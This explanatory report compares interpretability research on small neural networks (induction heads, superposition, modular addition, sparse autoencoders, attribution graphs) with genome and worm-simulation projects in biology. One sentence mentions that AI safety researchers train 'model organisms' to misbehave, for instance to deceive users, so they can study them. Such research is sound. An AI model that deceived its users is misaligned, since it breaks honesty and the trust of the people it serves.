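Other microbes also have many uncharacterized genes. Fission yeast, a distant relative of baker's yeast, had 616 unknown genes out of 5,058 (12%) in December 2025, according to *PomBase in 2026*, an account of the species' database. A gene is unknown by this count if nobody has linked it to any broad biological process. In *E. coli*, one of the best-studied bacteria, about 34% of genes lack experimental evidence of their function, according to *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?*.

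Some unexplained ORFs may not be genes, but this can account for only part of the total, because 688 doubtful ORFs are already in a separate class in the database. When geneticists examined the remaining unknowns in 2007, there were still more than 1,000. The vast majority had been evident in the original sequence, and about half contained a recognisable protein domain.

Biological explanations are more convincing. Deleting a gene may have no visible effect if another gene can back it up or if the gene matters only in growing conditions that nobody has tested, and this also makes its function hard to identify. Many of the unknown genes also have no relatives in other species, so biologists cannot infer their functions from related genes there and may see less reason to study them. For example, *YGL081W* encodes a protein of 320 amino acids with no known relatives, and researchers did not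 connect it to DNA repair until 2025.

Tantoso and colleagues think the way science is funded is also to blame. They searched about 100,000 papers for the names of yeast genes and divided the credit for each paper among the genes it mentioned. About 45% of the literature went to 235 genes, less than 4% of the total. Research on a gene tended to accelerate only after about 30 papers had mentioned it. Reaching that point usually took around 15 years and, by their estimate, cost at least $8 million. A young scientist with a five-year grant would take a large risk by choosing an unknown gene.

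They also found that the number of genes appearing in the literature for the first time fell from about 300 a year in the late 1990s to about 30. They conclude that sequencing the genome did not speed up the discovery of gene functions. This part of their argument is weaker because first mentions had to decline. The search found only 640 genes that no paper had mentioned, about two years' worth at the old rate. The steepest rise in first mentions, from 1989 to 1997, also coincided almost exactly with the sequencing project.

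Their figures for later stages of research are harder to dismiss. Almost 4,000 genes each have less than the equivalent of five full papers, and only about 70 pass that level each year. At that rate, the rest would take about another 55 years. With so many little-studied genes left, a shortage of them cannot explain the slow pace. Automation might help. In *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026) have applied automated laboratories to the problem.

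### A worm with every part listed

Biologists have the worm's genome, cell lineage and wiring diagram, but they still cannot simulate its behaviour accurately. In a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, a researcher working on such a simulation writes that a successful one should respond to a poke or a flash of light as a real worm would, and that its behaviour should not drift from the real worm's over time.

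Attempts to simulate the worm go back to a 1991 model of its movement. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control movement, and its virtual worm responded to touches on the head. But the group did not know the electrical properties of the nerve cells or the strengths of their connections, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. That response is therefore weak evidence that the model works like a real worm. With thousands of connections to adjust and only a few behaviours to match, many sets of values could fit equally well but might lead to different predictions about everything else the worm does.

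OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, aimed to build a complete and realistic model. That year David Dalrymple, who was working on a parallel project at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012. OpenWorm still existed in 2025, but in the previous decade it had made little progress towards simulating the whole nervous system. Newer models made fewer assumptions, but none met the essay's standard.

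The main obstacle was a lack of measurements from living worms. Biologists had made the wiring diagram by slicing dead worms and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. The pictures show which cells connect, but not how strongly one affects another, how much input a cell needs before it responds, or how these properties change as the worm learns. For decades researchers could measure these properties only by attaching electrodes to individual cells, and a skilled researcher could manage about three at a time.

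The fly now has a wiring diagram too, and Philip Shiu built a simplified model from it. When he activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, it correctly predicted activity in the cells that extend the fly's mouthparts. Other researchers have used the model to predict which cells take part in grooming and movement. Shiu does not present it as a simulation of the whole brain, because it relies on assumed values for how the cells behave.

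Researchers can now record activity throughout a living worm's brain by giving the worm a protein that glows when calcium enters an active nerve cell and filming it with fast microscopes. The essay's author argues that these recordings could supply the missing values and make an accurate simulation possible. This would take data from thousands of worms, because the same nerve cell can differ between animals. The original wiring diagram was also a composite of five worms.

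## 2021 to 2023: small neural networks taken apart

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have the measurements that people simulating the worm lacked. They can read the exact strength of every connection, record the activity of every part on any input, and delete a part to see what changes. Between 2021 and 2023 they used this access to take apart several very small networks. The best-known results explained how a small language model repeats patterns in a text, how a network can store more than it seems to have room for, and how a network adds numbers on a circle.

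### Features, circuits and superposition

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers arrange neurons in layers. The activity of a layer with 500 neurons is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a space with 500 dimensions.

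A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found it hard to define the term more exactly. If any function of the input counts, then a mixture of "cat" and "car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything new that a network learns. They tentatively chose a third definition, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron dedicated to, and admitted that it was slightly circular.

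Some neurons in image networks respond to one clear feature. Many neurons, especially in language models, respond to several unrelated ones. Researchers therefore usually look for a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, a pattern that may involve many neurons. In a well-known example, language software represents each word as a list of numbers, and subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

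Superposition could explain the mixed neurons. A space with 500 dimensions can fit only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these to represent many more features than it has neurons. The features would interfere with one another, because whenever one is present, the activity also points slightly in the direction of others.

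Researchers also look for circuits, the connected parts of a network that carry out a computation. They can test their account of a circuit by building it themselves. For example, one group replaced the parts of a curve detector in an image network with handmade ones, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

A toy model, in the narrow sense used here, is a tiny network built to exhibit one phenomenon, usually with invented data, so its makers know in advance which features the data contain. Researchers often use "toy" more broadly for any small network. A small trained network learns a real or algorithmic task, such as predicting text or adding numbers, and researchers have to discover how it does so. In genomics, the closest equivalent of a toy model is Weber and Myers's simulation of shotgun sequencing, which could show only what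 followed from their assumptions about repeats. A small trained network is more like the yeast genome, which is simpler than the human genome but still contains many features that nobody designed.

### The case for starting small

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), mostly at the AI company Anthropic, gave the most direct argument for studying small networks first in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They wanted to understand transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Large transformers of the time were complex (GPT-3 had 96 layers), so they thought it most fruitful to start with the simplest possible transformers, find simple patterns in them, and then look for the same patterns in larger ones.

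This works only if the patterns recur. Small and large transformers have no common ancestor to make that likely, only similar designs and training.

Sharkey and colleagues also argue that biologists who concentrate on a few species can check their results against earlier work and reuse its tools. Their review names genomics and neuroscience as fields that benefit from this. They ask which network should be the *Drosophila melanogaster* of interpretability. The ideal network would be cheap, open to everyone and representative of many others. Its training would be repeatable and use public data, and researchers would have several versions trained from different random starting values. The field has not agreed on a candidate, and popular choices such as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, meet only some of these conditions.

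The same review warns that researchers who want to make powerful models safe might spend years perfecting methods that work only on small networks. It recommends pursuing practical goals alongside the work on small networks.

Others have made looser comparisons with biology. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note, calls such analogies underrated compared with those from physics. A forum post, *the pea the mouse and the llm*, notes that Mendel studied heredity in peas because their traits were easy to isolate and count. Nobody in the field seems to have compared small networks with the genome pilots. That comparison is this report's own, and interpretability researchers have not endorsed it.

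The phrase "model organism" can also mislead, because in AI safety it usually means a model, not necessarily a small one, that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. For instance, they might train it to deceive its users.

### Induction heads

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

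In 2021, Elhage and colleagues mainly explained attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give every earlier token, then copies information from the tokens with the most weight. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those tokens. One set of numbers in the head determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines what it copies from them.

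Ordinary transformers also have layers of neurons, called MLP layers, that process each token separately. The group left these out because it had made little progress in understanding them. The remaining parts mostly add their outputs together, so the group could rewrite the network as a sum of paths from input to output and examine each path by itself.

A transformer with no layers can use only the current token, so it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, it can also use an earlier token. An attention head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind", as in "keep it in mind", and the same head might attend from "at" back to "keep" and raise the score of "bay".

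The group could see from the weights that this causes errors. What the head copies depends only on the token it attends to, so attending to "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". This also makes "keep it in bay" and "keep it at mind" more likely. The group often found mistakes of this kind. They are good evidence for the method, because the group could predict behaviour that nobody would have wanted from a description of the weights.

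Even so, their understanding was limited. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a table of what one head copies has 2.5 billion entries. The group compared this to understanding a large database, because they fully understood the algorithm but nobody could keep all the contents in mind.

With two layers, the network learned a more general algorithm. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. If A and B stand for any two tokens, the rule is

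[A][B] … [A] → [B]

The invented example below shows how two heads carry it out. The last line shows what the head in the first layer adds at each position.

```
Position:          1     2     3     4     5
Token:             red   fox   sat   by    red
Token before it:   -     red   fox   sat   by
```

The head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. Position 2 now holds both "fox" and the information that "red" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, "red" at position 5, with the copied information at every earlier position. It finds a match at position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the score of "fox".

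A single layer cannot do this. When a head in the first layer compares positions 5 and 2, it has access only to the tokens "red" and "fox", and nothing about "fox" shows that "red" came before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information to position 2 before a later head can use it.

The group tested this account by giving the network a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times. Random tokens follow no grammar, so nothing the network had learned about English could help it predict them. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The group also checked the heads' two sets of weights directly and found them strongly biased towards matching identical tokens and copying them, as the account required.

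The group called the omission of MLP layers a major weakness. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the group expected to explain less than a third of a large model without analysing them.

### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. They suspected that these heads were responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts better.

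"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

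Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form them, never learned much from context. This suggested that induction heads help models learn from context, but something else might have caused both changes, particularly as most of the models were trained on the same text in the same order.

Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads caused in-context learning, this change should make it appear in one-layer models and start earlier in deeper ones, and it did. They also deleted individual heads from trained models more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

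They did not run these deletion tests on their largest models because a bigger model has more heads to delete and each test takes more compute. By their estimate, testing a model with 1,000 times as many parameters would take about 10,000 times as much compute. They rated their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and mechanism |
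| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

A rating of "medium" seems generous for the evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning in large models. The best evidence comes from deleting heads, and there is none of it for large models. Altering the transformer also had less effect on larger models.

The group found heads in a 40-layer model that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One worked across English, French and German, attending to the word in the earlier sentence that should come next in the translation. This suggests that the rule can extend from identical tokens to similar ones. But the translating head scored only 0.20 on the group's copying measure, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally, so it is a less clear example of an induction head.

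Large models also contain heads that follow the rule found in two-layer ones, and researchers knew to look for them because of the small networks. The method transferred less well, because tracing every path through the weights was impractical in models with many layers and MLPs. Olsson and colleagues instead identified induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. Their follow-up provides little evidence about whether the 2021 paper persuaded outsiders, because largely the same people wrote both.

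### The toy model of superposition

Researchers had suspected superposition for some time, but they could not list a real network's true features and check how the network stored them. The 2022 toy model avoided this problem by using invented features.

Each input *x* is a list of *n* feature values. A feature is absent, with value 0, with probability *S*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, by multiplying it by a table of weights *W*. It then tries to recover the original by using the same table in reverse (*W*ᵀ), adding a constant *b* for each feature, and applying ReLU:

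*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

where the sum covers all the inputs and all the features, and *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Each column of *W* is the direction that the network has given to one feature.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, so the network must store two numbers as one. It could drop the second feature, or it could use *W* = (1, −1), which stores the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ and gives the features opposite directions. Suppose *b* is zero, the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent. The stored number is then 0.8. Multiplying it by the same weights gives 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so both outputs are correct. Without ReLU, the output for the absent feature would be −0.8.

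The method fails when both features are present. If their values are 0.8 and 0.6, the stored number is 0.2 and the network recovers 0.2 and 0. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if both features are rarely present together.

For two equally important features, the break-even point is where dropping one feature gives the same expected error as representing both in opposite directions. Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the probability that a feature is present. If the network drops a feature, the best constant output is that feature's average value, which leaves an expected error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. If it represents the features in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are present, which has probability *p*². The error in those cases averages 1/3, so the expected error is *p*²/3.

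| Probability that a feature is present | Error if the network drops one | Error with opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Opposite directions are better whenever *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. At 1%, they reduce the error about a hundredfold.

The trained networks behaved as this reasoning suggests. With five features of varying importance in two dimensions, a network that always saw every feature stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, so a feature with value 1 adds about 0.31 to each of its two neighbours. A small negative *b* removes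 some of this interference. The other two features receive negative amounts, all of which ReLU removes.

Elhage and colleagues then trained larger models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had. These fractions clustered at a few values, including 1/2 for features arranged in opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 2/3 for triangles. The best arrangement also changed abruptly as features became rarer or more important.

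These experiments showed that training can produce superposition and explained when superposition helps a network. They could not show that language models use it, because the group had chosen data with many rare features and a network with too few dimensions for them. The group wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model. As evidence about large models, the toy model had the same weakness as the simulation in which Weber and Myers had assumed that repeats were short.

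The toy model mainly influenced later research. If features overlap, examining neurons one by one will often fail, so researchers need a way to separate the overlapping directions. This was a large part of the case for sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) were still using toy models in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* to study connections that exist only because features overlap. They consider these connections a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example.

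### Modular addition

Modular addition works like addition on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113. Their main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly while doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. The researchers wanted to know what the network had learned and whether the change was really sudden.

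The network's algorithm turns numbers into angles. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*. It then combines the two points using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

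Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer, and going once round the clock doesn't change it because cosines repeat.

One frequency would work in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the correct answer 1, so a tiny error could change the result. The network added the scores from five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another.

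The group tested this account in several ways:

- **Weights.** The table that turns the neurons' activity into scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies. What remained was less than 0.55% of its size.
- **Neurons.** For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity.
- **Outputs.** The formula for the scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.
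- **Deletions.** Removing any of the five frequencies made the network much worse. Removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

The deletions are the most convincing evidence, because a pattern in the weights might have no effect on the answers. In another test, the group removed only the ten directions of neuron activity that carried the five sines and five cosines. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

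The group then used the algorithm to examine training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them, so that they could track the algorithm before it affected the answers to new pairs. These measurements showed a sequence that test scores alone could not have revealed. The network first memorised its training examples. The algorithm then developed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm.

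This work was mainly a successful test of method. Nanda and colleagues called it a proof of concept and said it had taken a lot of manual work that would have to be automated for larger models. The algorithm itself was less obviously useful, since there is little need for a language model that can do addition modulo 113.

### The same task, a different algorithm

Nanda and colleagues had repeated their analysis on networks with other sizes, depths and random starting points, with broadly similar results. But in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that a modest change in design could lead to a different algorithm. They trained two one-layer transformers to add numbers on a clock with 59 positions. One was ordinary, and the other had its attention fixed so that it gave every token the same weight. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

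The ordinary transformer used the algorithm already described, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, and learned attention makes that possible. The transformer with fixed attention used an algorithm they called the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4, and 6 and 10. The midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line that joins 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. This method requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, rather than multiplication.

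The weak point of the Pizza is the centre of the circle. The numbers 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. No two of 59 positions are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still give unreliable answers. The two formulas for the score show the difference:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

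The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm approaches zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. The network compensated by using several circles, each with different pairs of numbers opposite each other. Its accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so a rough fit would not have ruled it out. Some of the tests by Nanda and colleagues would probably not have distinguished the two algorithms either, because both rely on a few frequencies and fail without them. Zhong and colleagues needed tests designed to distinguish them, such as checking whether the scores depended on the distance between the two inputs.

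The researchers next trained many networks in which attention was partly fixed. As they let attention vary more, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Many networks fitted neither description well. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain.

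Nanda and colleagues explained their network correctly, but their account did not apply to every network that could do the same sum. This greatly limits what a complete account of one small network can establish. A biologist who sequences one yeast cell learns nearly everything about the genome of another cell from the same strain, but networks that learn the same task are not guaranteed to be so alike. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want several copies of any network that serves as a standard.

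Later researchers looked for what the different solutions have in common. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach from modular addition to other mathematical operations, but Sharkey and colleagues list it among the cases where other researchers later explained the same behaviour differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposed a more general description meant to cover the competing algorithms. By 2026 modular addition had become a standard problem, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) used it to examine why training produces sines and cosines.

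## 2023 to 2026: methods carried from small networks to large ones

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders could separate the overlapping features that superposition produces. Between 2023 and 2025 they took the method from a one-layer transformer to commercial language models, so its history is a good test of whether a method developed on a small network still works on a large one.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

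A sparse autoencoder takes the activity of one layer, *x*, and rewrites it using a dictionary of features, which usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. It first calculates a list *f*, with one value for each feature. It then adds up the features' directions in those proportions to get a reconstruction, *x̂*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

In the basic version, training reduces the loss

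*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, with weight λ.

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores five features in the directions of a regular pentagon, as in the toy model, and only the third feature is present, with value 1. The autoencoder could reconstruct this activity perfectly by giving the third feature a value of 1, or by giving each of its two neighbours a value of about 1.62, because the neighbours' sideways parts cancel. The penalty is λ in the first case and about 3.24λ in the second, so training favours the single correct feature.

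The penalty also makes feature values too low. If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the third feature is 0.95 instead of 1. Later versions changed the penalty partly for this reason. A deeper problem is that training rewards short descriptions of the activity, so researchers have to test separately whether the network itself uses the same features.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer whose MLP layer had 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 features and closely studied one with 4,096. Many of its features responded to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, whereas most of the neurons responded to a mixture. In larger dictionaries, broad features split into narrower ones. Yeast biologists could estimate the total number of genes from one chromosome,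 but there was no comparable total for features.

The following year Adly Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the group held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The method could therefore find meaningful features in a model far larger than the one it was developed on.

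The largest dictionary lacked features for some things the model knew. The model could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a feature. About 65% of the dictionary's features never became active, so a lack of room does not fully explain the gaps.

Two results from 2025 raised further doubts about sparse autoencoders. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activity, detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder features did, especially kinds of request that were missing from the training data. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using the same data and changing only the random starting values. The resulting dictionaries had only about 30% of their features in common. A biologist who sequenced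 the same genome twice and found 30% of the genes in common would suspect the method, although each dictionary might be a different sample from a much longer list of real features.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not explain how a model computes anything. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that the connections between sparse autoencoder features are hard to trace because each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, and every neuron applies its own nonlinear function. They instead explored transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a dictionary of sparse features. A transcoder therefore replaces the layer's neurons rather than describing their activity.

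In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. They trained it on a small 18-layer transformer and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The table compares their largest dictionaries with the earlier sparse autoencoders. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the GPT-4 figure, which comes from OpenAI's 2024 work.

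| Network | Features | How well the dictionary reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, MLP layer | 4,096 | Kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 34 million | Explained at least 65% of the variation in activity |
| GPT-4, one layer | 16 million | Left the model as good as one trained with 10% of the compute |
| 18-layer transformer, all MLP layers | 10 million | Reconstruction error of 11.5% |
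| Claude 3.5 Haiku, all MLP layers | 30 million | Reconstruction error of 21.7% |

Only the last two rows use the same measure. Haiku's dictionary had three times as many features as the smaller model's, and an average of 235 were active on each token, compared with 88. Its error was still almost twice as large.

Small errors also accumulate from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with transcoder features in place of all its MLP neurons, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They left out very easy prompts, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

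To study a prompt, the group added the missing activity back as error terms and fixed the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement gave exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and each feature's input was a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and tokens. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt could produce millions of arrows, so the group removed the least influential parts, which typically cut the number of features and other nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the explanation.

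Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Haiku correctly completes the statement "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step route, the group suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

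This kind of test matters because a replacement can produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder that covered each layer separately showed a chain of seven steps, all involving Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. That graph is much easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes. Overall, the graphs predicted fairly well how deleting one feature would affect another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when the group made the same change in the replacement and the original, the effects differed more and more in later layers.

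Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the commercial model's mechanisms. The graphs also show what information attention heads move, but not why they attend to one token rather than another. They therefore can't explain how an induction head finds the right earlier token, which is its essential step and one that researchers had already explained in a two-layer model.

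Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode soon worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe this work.

### Addition in language models

Researchers can use modular addition to follow a finding, rather than a method, from small networks to large ones. The small transformers placed numbers on circles and combined their angles. Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, without specific training in modular addition, so they might have learned something quite different.

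Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number by its position along a line and on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix. The table shows where the numbers in 36 + 59 = 95 fall on each circle.

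| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

On each circle, adding the first two positions gives the third, wrapping around past zero if necessary. The largest circle alone could identify the answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. The smaller circles help distinguish them, much as several frequencies did in modular addition.

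To test whether the models used this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and then inserted the helix for the original number. This restored the original answer nearly as well as inserting the model's full activity. They also traced the steps of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads bring the two numbers' helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum there, and later layers turn it into an answer. They concluded that the models used a form of the Clock, the algorithm found in the small transformers.

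The experiments in "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" showed that the layers received helices for the two numbers and produced one for the sum, but could not isolate the central step, the trigonometric calculation in between. This matters because the Pizza algorithm also uses circles but combines them differently. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

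Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They thought the models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a simple rule. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, this neuron and others with different rules together favour 158.

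In that model, about 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to at least one rule from a list. Deleting all the neurons for a rule reduced accuracy from 95% to about 66% on problems where the rule applied, and reduced it less on other problems. But the researchers wrote the list after looking at the neurons, and they counted a match when a neuron's strongest responses overlapped with a rule's predictions by more than 60%. The 91% therefore shows that the rules describe the neurons fairly well, but the model could still have a more general method.

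The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku partly reconcile the two accounts. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features gives an estimate near 92, and another gives the last digit, 5, from 6 plus 9. Together they produce 95. A feature for "the answer ends in 5" is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, but it also corresponds to a position on the circle that repeats every ten numbers. The estimate near 92 resembles an imprecise position on the larger circle. Ameisen and colleagues see their results as broadly compatible with both studies. They also found important features that circles do not describe well, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

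The heuristics also apply outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature was active because the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the group replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. A small network trained only on addition could not have shown this, because it would have had no other tasks in which to reuse the feature.

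### A prediction that failed

Calculations with months test more directly whether findings about modular addition in small transformers apply to large language models. Language models represent the months in order as points on a circle, and finding the month six months after August is addition on a clock with 12 positions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February. Results from the small transformers had suggested that a large model would instead move around the circle.

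They showed this by copying activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of the activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". In the other direction, activity from the question about August made the model answer an ordinary sum with 14 or sometimes 114. The model also distinguished sums of 9 and 21 at this stage, although both lead to September. If it had been adding within a 12-month cycle, it would already have treated them as the same.

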